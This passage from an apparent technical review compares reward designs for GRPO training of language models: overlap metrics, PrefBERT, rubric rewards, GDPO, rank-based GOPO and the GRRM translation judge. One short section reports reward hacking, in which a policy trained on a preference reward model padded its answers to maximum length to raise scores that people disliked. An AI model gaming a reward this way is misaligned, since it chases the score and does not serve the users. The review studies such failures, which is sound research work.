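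*Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, an early draft of the work by Liang, Li and colleagues, gives an example in which the prompt asks for 66 words supporting a petition to save *The Exorcist*. One answer has 688 words and misreads the request, and a human rated it 1 out of 5. The other has 58 words and received a 4.

| Scorer | 688-word answer (rated 1) | 58-word answer (rated 4) |
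|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| BERTScore | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Preference-trained reward model | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| PrefBERT | 0.45 | 0.82 |

BERTScore compares the two texts using word vectors instead of exact words. Liang and colleagues object that the overlap metrics barely distinguish the answers. In a group of two, however, standard GRPO uses only the order of the scores, so ROUGE-L would favour the better answer as strongly as PrefBERT would. But a chance difference in wording can reverse a gap as small as 0.02. BERTScore and the reward model already rank the answers in the wrong order here, and GRPO would favour the worse answer just as strongly.

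Li and colleagues then trained a three-billion-parameter model with each reward, using groups of four, and had GPT-4 and human raters score the results from 1 to 5.

| Reward used in training | GPT-4 marks of 4 or 5 | Human marks of 4 or 5 | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 53% | 38% | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 41% | 42% | 182 |
| BERTScore | 48% | 41% | 180 |
| Preference-trained reward model | 72% | 32% | 710 |
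| PrefBERT | 71% | 51% | 258 |

GPT-4 rated the model lower after training on the overlap metrics than before it. Training on the reward model led to clear reward hacking. The reward model's scores rose with length, and by step 60 the policy was writing answers of the maximum allowed length. GPT-4 rated these answers highly, but people disliked them.

The human figures are rough. Four of the study's authors rated answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model had written which answer. The published numbers also contain an error, because PrefBERT's overall 51% is lower than its result on each of the three datasets combined in that figure (55% to 60%).

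PrefBERT does not take the prompt as input, so it can detect that an answer violates an instruction only if the answer also differs from the reference. It may also give a low score to a good answer that takes a different approach from the reference. Another possible limit is a bias towards structured formatting, such as headings and lists. The policy trained on PrefBERT used such formatting in 81% of its answers, up from 29%. The raters often found this easier to read, but a reward that favoured formatting would produce the same change whether or not the content improved.

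### Rubrics: one overall mark or a weighted sum

A rubric makes the standard explicit, and it can contain requirements that no single reference answer shows. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, working from a reference answer. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. They tested two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In the first, a judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

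$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. The weight w is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. In the second method, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one overall mark from 1 to 10.

One of their examples asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, so the weights add up to 5.3. An answer that gets only the recommended dose wrong loses one essential criterion and scores 4.3/5.3 = 0.81. An answer with the right dose that omits the calculation steps and the patient's data loses two important criteria and scores 3.9/5.3 = 0.74, which is lower than the score for the wrong dose. A judge giving an overall mark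 could instead treat the dose as decisive.

The overall mark produced better policies than the weighted sum, even though it has only 10 levels and the weighted sum can take 34 values on the bicarbonate rubric. So more levels don't guarantee a better signal. The weights also seem to matter little. On 1,000 questions from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, a policy trained without the importance labels scored 38.8%, and one trained with them scored 37.2%.

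Gunjal and colleagues report that training with rubrics improves HealthBench scores by up to 31%, relative to training with a judge that gives a mark from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Part of that gain comes from the reference answer used to write the rubric. In a smaller experiment that varied the two separately, the trained policy scored 23.9% when the judge had neither, 31.7% with only a reference, 32.0% with a rubric written without a reference, and 35.9% with a rubric written from one. The rubric therefore adds about 8 points without a reference and about 4 with one. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, which may favour policies trained that way, although the gain carried over to a multiple-choice science test.

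Rubrics fail when a judge gives credit for a criterion too easily. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for cases where an answer earns points for a criterion without containing anything that supports it. It caps the credit according to how much of the requirement the answer covers and how well the answer supports its claims.

### When one criterion drowns another

Even when every score is right, adding criteria together can give some of them more influence than the developer intended. *Decomposer* (2026), a study of turning music into programs, notes that the components that vary most can dominate the total, whatever their intended weights. For example, suppose a judge scores four translations for faithfulness and style, and the developer wants both to count equally. If style varies a lot and faithfulness varies little, style can largely determine how the translations rank.

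| Translation | Faithfulness | Style | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Advantage after separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0.5 | 1.34 | 0.11 | 1.34 |
| B | 0.82 | 0.1 | 0.92 | −1.41 | −0.97 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.9 | 1.70 | 1.41 | 0.97 |
| D | 0.78 | 0.5 | 1.28 | −0.11 | −1.34 |

A and D have the same style score, but A is the most faithful of the four translations and D is the least. Summing the scores still gives both an advantage close to zero, so the policy learns almost nothing about faithfulness.

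The last column shows the method of *GDPO*. For each criterion separately, it subtracts the group's mean and divides by the standard deviation. This gives A 1.34 for faithfulness and 0 for style. The method then adds each answer's results and normalises the totals across the whole batch, so that advantages don't grow with the number of criteria.

Normalising each criterion separately also keeps some distinctions that normalising the sum loses. If one of two rollouts meets no criteria, standard GRPO gives the other an advantage of +1 whether it meets one criterion or both. Under GDPO (before the batch step), the advantage is twice as large for meeting both. *GDPO* also claims, mistakenly, that the method can separate three rollouts when the first two meet only one criterion and the third meets only the other. Each rollout's two normalised scores then cancel exactly. When all the rollouts in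 a group have the same total, GDPO can never separate them with two equally weighted criteria, though it sometimes can with three or more.

If the 0.02 differences in faithfulness in the worked example are only noise in the judge's scores, GDPO amplifies that noise until it is as strong as the real differences in style. The method suits criteria that a program can check exactly, which are mostly what its developers tested. In the tool-calling runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with standard GRPO. In mathematics with a length limit, a model of similar size scored 29.4% on a hard competition test after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. GDPO thus kept accuracy close to the original model's 29.8% while cutting overlong answers from 91.5% to 6.5%. None of the experiments covered open-ended writing.

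### Easy criteria saturate first

In the mathematics runs, the policy learned to keep its answers short within about 100 steps, but its accuracy dropped as it did. Reducing the length reward's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how strictly a seven-billion-parameter policy kept to the limit, and the balance between length and accuracy clearly shifted only at 0.25. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on the same test from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

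When every rollout in a group meets a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to every reward, so the policy learns nothing from it. *RuACT* (2026) measured how often this happens when training a four-billion-parameter model on medical questions. In 122,768 observations, each of one criterion in one group, every rollout met the criterion in 36% and none did in 25%. Only the remaining 39% contributed to the updates.

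Changing the weight of a saturated criterion has no effect, because the criterion adds the same amount to every rollout's reward and subtracting the group mean removes it. Saturation also changes the effect of the other weights. If every rollout meets all the essential criteria and they differ only on an optional one, dividing by the standard deviation makes the optional criterion's advantages as large as an essential one's would have been.

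*RuACT* splits saturated criteria into narrower ones that some rollouts meet and others don't, and the original criterion shares its weight with them. A separate judge saw differences in quality among the rollouts for 71% of saturated criteria. But splitting alone raised the average over four benchmarks only to 57.34%, compared with 56.52% for GRPO and 57.28% for a method that reweights criteria. The refined rewards agreed with an independent judge 60.8% of the time, up from 57.7%, so many of the new distinctions may be wrong. The full method also teaches the policy the criteria that no rollout meets, by training it towards the output it produces when the prompt states them, and it reached 59.12%. Stating such a criterion in the prompt raised the rate at which the untrained model met it from 1% to 91%.

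Tian and colleagues replace saturated criteria instead of splitting them. A language model compares the current rollouts and writes new criteria for differences that the rest of the rubric misses. On video script writing, the average score over four training runs rose from 71.98 with fixed rubrics to 75.80. Replacements that named a flaw to avoid gained the most, twice as much as those that named a quality to achieve, perhaps because a flaw can be fixed in many ways and the criterion doesn't prescribe one. Two other methods, which revised still-useful criteria as well as saturated ones, did worse than fixed rubrics. GPT-5.4 wrote the new criteria and scored the final scripts, which could inflate the gain, but human raters also preferred the scripts from training with replaced criteria.

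### When a graded score is enough

A graded score is a sound choice when the metric is accurate on the rollouts the policy produces. The *SSR-Zero* result suggests that COMET and CometKiwi meet this condition for Chinese and English with a seven-billion-parameter policy. For another language or a stronger policy, a developer could have people compare some of the policy's rollouts and check how often the metric matches their judgments, especially on close pairs.

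An imperfect score is good enough when responses differ widely in quality, because those differences outweigh the judge's errors. This favours graded scores early in training and on tasks where the policy still makes serious mistakes.

The judging budget may determine whether to score rollouts independently or compare them in pairs. Scoring 16 rollouts independently takes 16 judgements, while comparing every pair takes 120. A weighted rubric also takes 120 if the judge checks an average of 7.5 criteria separately for each rollout, but only 16 if it gives each rollout one overall mark. A rubric makes smaller judges more useful. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with judges of several sizes, and the policies scored 0.250 to 0.279 with a rubric and 0.220 to 0.254 without one. The rubric improved scores most with the smallest judge, which had seven billion parameters.

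## Turning scores into ranks

A developer who distrusts the size of the gaps between an evaluator's scores can use only their order. The evaluator still scores each rollout alone, but the training program sorts the group by score and computes the advantages from the ranks. This is the easiest way to get a ranked reward because it takes a few lines of code and no extra judging.

### Two rules for spacing the ranks

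Niu and colleagues use a linear rule for tasks without a checker. (For mathematics, their main version adds a small rank bonus to the checker's verdict.) Let ρ be a rollout's rank, with 1 for the best, and let ρ_max be the last rank in the group. The reward is

$$s_i = \frac{\rho_{\max} - \rho_i}{\rho_{\max} - 1}$$

The best rollout gets 1, the worst gets 0, and the others fall at equal intervals between them. GRPO then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation as usual. Every group of eight rollouts without ties has the same eight ranks, so it has the same advantages (±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22) whatever the original scores were.

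Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, skip the reward and set the advantages directly. Their method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, gives the best rollout +2 and the worst −2, and spaces the rest evenly:

$$A_i = 2 - (\rho_i - 1)\,\frac{4}{G - 1}$$

In a group of eight, the advantages are ±2, ±1.43, ±0.86 and ±0.29. Each is 1.31 times the corresponding value from the linear rule, so the two methods differ only in scale.

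Choi and colleagues justify ranking by arguing that a reward model trained on pairwise preferences should predict which answer is better more reliably than how much better it is.

### One extreme score and three close ones

Their own example has five rollouts. (The GRPO column uses a standard deviation that divides by G − 1.)

| Reward | GRPO advantage | GOPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.71 | 2 |
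| 0.1 | −0.20 | 1 |
| 0.0 | −0.26 | 0 |
| −0.1 | −0.33 | −1 |
| −1.0 | −0.92 | −2 |

The reward of 3.0 raises the mean to 0.4, so GRPO gives the other four rollouts negative advantages, including the second best. Ranking prevents one extreme score from determining the sign of every other advantage. Under GOPO, the second-best rollout gets +1, and it would still get +1 if the top reward were 30.

This protection matters more in large groups. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the largest advantage GRPO can assign is (G − 1)/√G, which a rollout gets when all the others share a different reward. This maximum is 2.5 in a group of 8 and 7.9 in a group of 64, while GOPO's advantages never exceed 2.

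Ranking discards the size of the gaps between rewards. The rewards 0.1, 0.0 and −0.1 in the middle of the table are almost equal, and GRPO's advantages for them span only 0.13, but GOPO's span 2, half of the full range. In GOPO, a gap of 0.1 counts as one step, and so does the gap of 2.9 between the top two rollouts. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater would prefer the better answer 52.5% of the time when the gap is 0.1 and 95% of the time when it is 2.9.

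Pairwise training also fits the gaps between scores as predictions of how often raters will agree, so the argument from pairwise training doesn't show that the gaps are worthless. Ranking discards useful information about which comparisons to trust if the predictions are accurate, but mostly error if they are badly off, perhaps because the policy now writes text unlike the training pairs. Choi and colleagues didn't measure how accurate these predictions were for their reward models.

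### Wrong orders and ties

Converting scores to ranks cannot correct an evaluator that puts rollouts in the wrong order, and it can increase the effect of a small mistake. Suppose a judge scores the earlier translations, worth 95, 90, 85 and 40, as 90, 91, 85 and 40, putting the best two in the wrong order by one point. With scores, the best translation gets an advantage of 0.64 and the second-best gets 0.68, so the mistake hardly matters. With standardised ranks, they get 0.45 and 1.34, so the policy moves three times as strongly towards the second-best translation as towards the best.

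Ranking also doesn't correct a large scoring error that puts the wrong rollout first. If the 3.0 in the five-rollout example went to a long, padded answer that the reward model overrated, ranking would keep that score from distorting the mean for the other four rollouts, but the padded answer would still receive the highest advantage.

GOPO's formula has no rule for exact ties. Suppose a judge gives all four translations a 90. A program that sorts them anyway will assign advantages of 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2, perhaps by their position in the list, and the whole update will be noise. Pronesti and colleagues avoid this in their own method by giving tied rollouts the average of the ranks they occupy. All four translations then get rank 2.5 and an advantage of 0, so they add no noise to the update, but the policy learns nothing from them.

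Average ranks also show that ranking adds nothing to a binary reward. If k of G rollouts pass, GOPO's spacing gives each of them

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \frac{2(G - k)}{G - 1}$$

This is the reward minus the group's mean, (G − k)/G, multiplied by the constant 2G/(G − 1). The same constant applies to the rollouts that fail, so the linear rule is Dr. GRPO with a larger step. Dividing its output by the standard deviation gives exactly the advantages of standard GRPO.

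Pronesti and colleagues compared GOPO and GRPO on a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, using two rewards. One came from a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution and rarely produces exact ties. The other was a binary check of the final answer. The figures are average accuracies over seven benchmarks.

| Reward | GRPO | GOPO |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | 36.4% | 37.1% |
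| Binary check | 37.4% | 36.0% |

As expected, ranks did slightly better with the fine-grained scores and worse with the binary check, but each figure comes from a single training run. The same paper reports a much larger gap on open-ended medical questions graded with a rubric, where GOPO scored 19.1% and GRPO 45.4%. That gap is weak evidence about ranking, because the GRPO policy had trained on correct answers and the GOPO policy only on process scores.

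A control experiment by Niu and colleagues suggests that an arbitrary order isn't always harmful. They ranked correct mathematics solutions above incorrect ones and shuffled the order within each set. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 36.3% with GRPO, 37.5% with the shuffled order and 38.0% with their trained ranker. About two thirds of the ranker's improvement over GRPO therefore needed no information about which correct solution was better. This is probably because the method limits penalties for correct answers. When every solution in a group is correct, a random order reinforces half of them and barely discourages the rest, so on balance the policy still moves towards correct solutions.

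### GOPO against GRPO

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to summarise posts, chat and follow instructions with explicit constraints. Each step used 128 prompts with eight rollouts per prompt, and reward models trained on preferences scored the rollouts.

For summaries and chat, GPT-5 compared answers from the two policies after equal numbers of training steps, with each pair shown in random order. It chose a winner on each of five criteria (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), and the answer that won a majority of them won the comparison. The table shows GOPO's average win rate over all checkpoints and three sampling temperatures, with the range in brackets.

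| Policy | Summaries | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.55 (0.51–0.62) | 0.51 (0.47–0.57) |
| 4 billion | 0.53 (0.46–0.60) | 0.53 (0.47–0.60) |
| 8 billion | 0.57 (0.52–0.61) | 0.53 (0.46–0.59) |

GOPO was slightly ahead on average in all six settings. Its lead was larger on summaries than on chat for the smallest and largest models. For the 4-billion-parameter model, GOPO's win rate on summaries averaged 0.56 over the first four checkpoints but 0.50 over the last three. Choi and colleagues claim that a GOPO policy is guaranteed to tie or win whenever training stops. This claim is too strong, because 22 of the 168 win rates they report are below one half.

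The instruction-following results are even closer. The benchmark, IFEval, uses a program to check constraints such as a ban on commas, so the score doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the best checkpoints of the two methods were less than one percentage point apart, although GOPO's came earlier in training.

### Comparing at equal drift

Equal numbers of steps do not make for an equal comparison, because GOPO's advantages are larger. The ranks from 1 to G have a variance of (G² − 1)/12, and GOPO places them 4/(G − 1) apart, so its mean squared advantage is

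$$\left(\frac{4}{G-1}\right)^2 \cdot \frac{G^2 - 1}{12} = \frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

With eight rollouts, GOPO's mean squared advantage is 1.71. GRPO's is always 1 because it divides by the standard deviation. Choi and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the variance of the gradient grows in proportion to the mean squared advantage. They expect this to move the policy away from its starting point faster, which they consider a benefit of GOPO.

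The GOPO policies did move faster. For the summarisation runs, the table shows when GOPO reached GRPO's final KL divergence and final validation reward (the average reward on held-out prompts). The last column gives the win rate of the GOPO checkpoint that matched GRPO's final reward against the final GRPO policy.

| Policy | Total steps | Step at which KL matches | Step at which reward matches | Win rate |
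|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 500 | 275 | 250 | 0.52 |
| 4 billion | 250 | 125 | 125 | 0.50 |
| 8 billion | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0.52 |

For the two larger models, one GOPO checkpoint matched the final GRPO policy in drift and reward, and the judge chose each about equally often. So ranking seems to have produced a policy of about the same quality in half the steps. The win rates near 0.6 come from comparisons in which one policy had drifted further than the other.

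Halving the number of steps would save a lot of computation, since each step requires 1,024 new rollouts. But a higher learning rate might speed up GRPO just as much, and Choi and colleagues didn't test one. They also didn't run GOPO with its advantages scaled down to GRPO's size, which would have shown whether the ranking itself helps.

Their stopping rule also favoured GOPO. They recorded the smallest model's KL divergence after 500 steps. For the larger models, they ended training when the GOPO policy reached that level, and they stopped GRPO at the same step, before it had reached that level.

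However, the size of the advantages may not fully explain the faster drift. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its size. Multiplying every advantage by 1.31 therefore changes Adam's steps very little, except by weakening the KL penalty relative to the reward.

The runs by Pronesti and colleagues, which used a version of Adam, are consistent with this. Their method uses GOPO's spacing but ranks every correct solution above every incorrect one. Its typical gradient was somewhat larger than GRPO's (0.27 against 0.22), yet it finished with a slightly lower KL divergence (0.016 against 0.018). GOPO finished at 0.024, but with a different reward. Larger advantages evidently don't always mean more drift, so the safest comparison is between checkpoints with the same measured KL divergence.

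### Jokes: a result in the other direction

Ajayi and Mitra (2026) found in *HumorGen* that a joke-writing model did worse when trained with ranks than with ratings. They collected 24 jokes for each prompt and rated each joke using a language model's pairwise judgments. They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model to imitate all 24, giving more weight to jokes with higher advantages. In a final tournament on 50 news headlines, the model's rating was 1,094 when the advantages came from the joke ratings and 955 when they came from ranks. The 95% confidence intervals are far from overlapping.

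Ajayi and Mitra conclude that the gaps between ratings carried information. In many groups, a few jokes stood clear of the rest, and even spacing hid this. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed something else too. The rank advantages had a standard deviation of 0.60, compared with 1 for the advantages from ratings, so the training weights were more even. The worse half of each group still received 26% of the total weight, and the model learned to imitate those jokes as well. (In GRPO, they would have had negative advantages.)

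Ranks thus did better than scores in an experiment where they produced larger advantages and worse in one where they produced smaller advantages, so neither experiment isolates the effect of discarding the gaps between scores.

### Ranks on WritingBench

The writing experiment by Niu and colleagues comes closer. Their linear rule keeps the advantages on the same scale as GRPO's, provided both methods divide by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with two preference-trained reward models, Skywork and URM, using either the raw scores or their ranks. They also trained it with their own new evaluator, the Ranking Reward Model. WritingBench covers six areas, from academic writing to advertising, and a language model trained as a critic marks the answers.

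| Training | Overall score |
|---|---|
| None | 70.06 |
| Supervised training | 70.90 |
| Skywork scores | 72.88 |
| Ranks of Skywork scores | 73.64 |
| URM scores | 73.12 |
| Ranks of URM scores | 74.71 |
| Ranking Reward Model | 81.33 |

Only two comparisons in the table isolate the effect of replacing scores with ranks, which added 0.76 points with Skywork and 1.59 with URM. All six areas improved with both reward models, by 0.13 to 1.83 points, but areas scored from the same training run are not independent tests.

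The table has no error ranges, but other experiments give a rough idea of the noise. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.5 points for several models' WritingBench scores over three runs. If the noise was similar here, the difference between two single results would have a standard deviation of up to 0.7. The gain with Skywork is then about the size of the noise and the gain with URM is more than twice as large, so ranks probably helped a little.

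The Ranking Reward Model produces the largest gain, 6.62 points above the best result from converted scores. It is a language model that reads four answers together and ranks them directly, without converting scores. Its last layer is a classifier with one class for each of the 24 possible orders. Eight answers would need 40,320 classes, so the method splits each group of eight into two sets of four.

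Ranking the rollouts in two separate sets loses information. If the four best rollouts land in the same set, the fourth best comes last there and gets the same local rank as the worst rollout in the other set. In mathematics, the method corrects some of these errors by sorting all eight rollouts again by correctness and length, but a writing task has no correctness check to use for this.

To make training data for the writing version, Niu and colleagues collected answers to 10,000 prompts from models of different sizes. They ordered the answers mostly by an existing reward model's scores, but used a stronger language model's order where those scores put an incorrect answer above a correct one. They trained the classifier on these orders with the usual classification loss, which treats the 24 classes as unrelated. The loss therefore treats swapping two neighbouring answers as just as wrong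 as reversing the whole list.

The new evaluator differs from Skywork and URM in its training data, the source of its labels and its reading of several answers at once, so the table cannot show which difference produced the 6.62 points. It does seem to judge writing better. When Niu and colleagues used each evaluator to choose among eight answers, without training the policy further, the Ranking Reward Model picked better answers than Skywork did. Better judgement could raise the policy's score regardless of how the program turned that judgement into numbers.

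Evaluators that score answers one at a time can also produce gains of this size. Weng and colleagues combined a rubric score, an overall mark and programmed checks into a graded reward, and Qwen3-4B's WritingBench score rose from 70.0 to 76.4 without any ranking. The two studies used different policies and training data, so their results don't show which approach is better.

Alternatively, the policy may have learned something that both the Ranking Reward Model and the WritingBench critic overvalue, such as length. Niu and colleagues report answer lengths for mathematics but not for writing. They could test the role of ranking more directly by training an ordinary reward model on the same 10,000 prompts and orders, then comparing its scores, their ranks and the classifier's output as rewards for the same policy.

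## Ranking the whole group in one judgement

The Ranking Reward Model reads four answers together but outputs only their order. Yang and colleagues built a translation judge, the Group Relative Reward Model (GRRM), that also writes out its reasons and scores each candidate. GRRM is a version of Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model with seven billion parameters, and it reads a source sentence and up to four candidate translations in one pass. GRPO uses GRRM's scores as rewards, not its ranks, so the method combines joint judging with a graded reward. GOPO instead starts with independent scores and converts them into ranks.

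### From candidates to rewards

The prompt contains the source text and the candidates, labelled A, B and so on. GRRM compares the candidates step by step, writes a ranking such as A > B = C, and then gives each candidate an integer score from 0 to 10.

Yang and colleagues publish an example for the sentence "I have a frog in my throat." One candidate is Chinese for "my voice is a little hoarse", and the other says that there seems to be a frog in the speaker's throat. GRRM's analysis explains the idiom and rejects the second candidate as a word-for-word rendering that misses it. The scores are 8 and 3. (The printed prompt lists the candidates in the opposite order from the analysis, apparently a slip in the documentation. The same mix-up during training would reward the wrong translation.)

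In policy training, these scores become rewards of 0.08 and 0.03, which give advantages of +0.025 and −0.025. Scores of 8 and 7 would have given only ±0.005. Since the program doesn't divide by the standard deviation, GRRM's scores need the right gaps as well as the right order.

### How GRRM learned to judge

The training data came from about 18,800 Chinese-English examples in TowerBlocks, a public dataset for translation models. For each source sentence, a small translation model produced two, three or four candidates (four in 60% of cases), and half of the time the pool also included the human reference. Gemini-2.5-Pro compared, ranked and scored the candidates in each group. Yang and colleagues then added copies of the groups with the candidates shuffled or some of them removed, so that GRRM would not learn to rely on a candidate's position.

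GRRM first learned to imitate Gemini's judgements, and was then trained as the policy in reinforcement learning. It wrote eight judgements of the same candidates, and a program rewarded each one for agreeing with Gemini's. Each judgement can therefore be checked against a reference answer, but that answer comes from another model rather than from human raters.

The main part of the reward is ranking accuracy, the share of candidate pairs that GRRM puts in the same order as Gemini. Let qᵢ be Gemini's score for candidate i, ŝᵢ the score from GRRM, and G the number of candidates:

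$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{\binom{G}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \mathbb{1}\big[\operatorname{sgn}(\hat{s}_i - \hat{s}_j) = \operatorname{sgn}(q_i - q_j)\big]$$

Here sgn is +1 if the first candidate of a pair scores higher, −1 if it scores lower and 0 if the two tie. The bracket is 1 when the two signs match and 0 otherwise, so a tie is counted as correct only if the reference also has a tie.

Suppose Gemini's ranking is A > B = C > D and GRRM's is A > B > C > D. The four candidates form six pairs. GRRM's ranking matches Gemini's on every pair except B–C, which is tied in Gemini's ranking, so GRRM's accuracy is 5/6, or 0.83.

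A further reward covers the size of the gaps. For each pair, the program measures how far GRRM's gap differs from Gemini's:

$$\delta_{ij} = \big|(\hat{s}_i - \hat{s}_j) - (q_i - q_j)\big|$$

The pair's reward is 1 if the gaps are equal, 0.6 if they differ by one point, 0.2 if they differ by two, and 0 if they differ by more. The margin reward is the average over all pairs. In the same example, suppose Gemini's scores are 9, 7, 7 and 3, and GRRM's are 9, 8, 7 and 4.

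| Pair | Gemini's gap | GRRM's gap | Same order | Margin reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 2 | 1 | yes | 0.6 |
| A–C | 2 | 2 | yes | 1.0 |
| A–D | 6 | 5 | yes | 0.6 |
| B–C | 0 | 1 | no | 0.6 |
| B–D | 4 | 4 | yes | 1.0 |
| C–D | 4 | 3 | yes | 0.6 |

The margin reward is 4.4/6 = 0.73, so the judgement earns 0.83 + 0.73 = 1.57 out of a possible 2.

A consistency gate ties the scores to the ranking that the analysis leads up to. If the written ranking differs from the order of the scores, the whole sum is set to 0. GRRM could give exactly Gemini's scores of 9, 7, 7 and 3 and still receive 0 if it had written A > B > C > D above them.

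Adding a point to every score leaves both rewards unchanged, so reinforcement learning teaches GRRM how candidates compare but not how good they are in absolute terms. In the first version of the study, it raised average accuracy on outside test sets modestly, from 62.3% after supervised learning to 64.0%. Most of GRRM's skill therefore came from imitating Gemini's comparisons.

### Accuracy against human ratings

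Yang and colleagues tested the evaluators on five sets of translations with professional human ratings and on the challenge set of idioms, slang and specialist terms. For comparison, they also trained two independent scorers from Qwen2.5-7B. One is a Bradley-Terry reward model, which outputs a number without written reasoning, and the other is a generative judge, which reasons in writing as GRRM does but reads one translation at a time. The table gives ranking accuracy in per cent, with the five human-rated sets averaged.

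| Evaluator | Human-rated sets | Challenge set | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 39.1 | 44.70 | 40.04 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, scoring each alone | 57.2 | 51.26 | 56.17 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, comparing | 66.4 | 88.89 | 70.11 |
| Independent generative judge | 50.6 | 38.38 | 48.56 |
| CometKiwi | 62.8 | 46.72 | 60.16 |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 62.8 | 58.84 | 62.11 |
| GRRM | 62.5 | 73.93 | 64.38 |

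Switching to joint judging, with no change except the prompt, improves Gemini by 9 points on the human-rated sets and 38 on the challenge set. DeepSeek-R1 also improves, from 51.69% to 67.73% overall.

GRRM is far more accurate than the independent generative judge on both kinds of test. Its lead over the Bradley-Terry model and CometKiwi comes entirely from the challenge set. Across the human-rated sets, both are slightly more accurate than GRRM, although neither can compare candidates. The Bradley-Terry model scores higher than GRRM on two of the five sets, and CometKiwi does so on four. The widest gap is in English-to-Chinese, where both score 66.49% and GRRM scores 62.12%. The identical figures may be a coincidence or a copying error. On 512 held-out groups that Gemini annotated, the Bradley-Terry model nearly matches GRRM, with 82.62% against 83.19%.

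A Bradley-Terry model is a hard baseline to beat in translation. In *ReMedy*, Tan and Monz trained a metric on pairwise preferences instead of fitting human ratings directly, and it achieved state-of-the-art results on 39 language pairs. They argue that human ratings are noisy and inconsistent, and that learning relative quality makes the metric more reliable.

The accuracy formula also puts continuous scorers at a disadvantage. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) proposed the same measure to give evaluators credit for recognising ties, which other rank statistics ignore or penalise. In its expert ratings, 42% to 53% of the pairs of translations of the same sentence had equal scores, mostly because neither translation contained an error. Two metrics with continuous scores tied on at most 1.3% of pairs, so they were wrong on nearly every pair that the experts tied. Language models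 that scored translations one at a time tied on 47% to 70% of pairs.

Deutsch and colleagues correct for this with tie calibration, which treats small score differences as ties and chooses the cutoff that gives each metric its best result. The correction would matter less for Yang and colleagues' groups, which contain fewer ties because they always include the translations with the highest and lowest human ratings. CometKiwi's 67% in English-to-Russian implies that at most a third of the pairs there tie. Even so, calibration would probably widen the lead of CometKiwi and the Bradley-Terry model over GRRM on the human-rated sets, because GRRM's whole-number scores can already produce ties.

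This handicap matters less in training. If CometKiwi gives two equally good translations 0.801 and 0.800, the formula counts an error, but the gap barely affects the update in GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation.

### What the challenge set measures

To build the challenge set, Yang and colleagues had a weak model translate hard-to-translate Chinese and English sentences four times each. They kept the version with the highest BLEURT score and paired it with an expert's translation. An evaluator is correct on a pair if it scores the expert's translation higher. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 396 pairs, which gives each result a standard error of about 2.5 points, so GRRM's 15-point lead over the Bradley-Terry model is far too large to be due to chance.

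The design favours a joint judge that picks a winner. The reference order never contains a tie, so every tie counts as an error, which is partly why the independent generative judge does worse than random scoring. Choosing the opponent by BLEURT may also make the test harder for metrics like CometKiwi, which were trained on similar human ratings and may give high scores to the same translations.

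The expert's translation also helps the joint judge, which may work out the meaning of an unfamiliar idiom by comparing a correct translation with a literal one. But during GRPO, all the candidates come from the policy. If all four rollouts misread the idiom in the same way, the judge can't find the error by comparing them and has to rely on its own knowledge. GRRM's 73.93% therefore probably overestimates its accuracy on hard sentences during training.

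The task also resembles GRRM's training, where human references often appeared among a model's samples. This resemblance alone cannot explain GRRM's lead, because the Bradley-Terry model was trained on the same annotated groups.

### Comparison, reasoning and better labels

Two existing translation evaluators compare candidates without writing an analysis. MT-Ranker reads a pair of translations and predicts which is better. COMET-poly scores one translation using another as context. On the challenge set, MT-Ranker reached 65.66% and COMET-poly 66.60%, well above the Bradley-Terry model and CometKiwi but below GRRM. Yang and colleagues conclude that seeing another candidate helps and that written reasoning adds more.

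The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. GRRM also differs from both evaluators in its base model and in its training on Gemini's judgements. A cleaner test would be to train Qwen2.5-7B on the same groups to output a ranking without any analysis.

On the human-rated sets, MT-Ranker averages 54% and COMET-poly 51%, both below CometKiwi, which scores one translation at a time. MT-Ranker and COMET-poly weren't designed for larger groups. Yang and colleagues used a rating formula from chess to combine MT-Ranker's pairwise judgements into a ranking, and they gave COMET-poly one other candidate, chosen at random, as context for each score. The results are therefore weak evidence about joint judging, though they show that access to another candidate doesn't guarantee accuracy.

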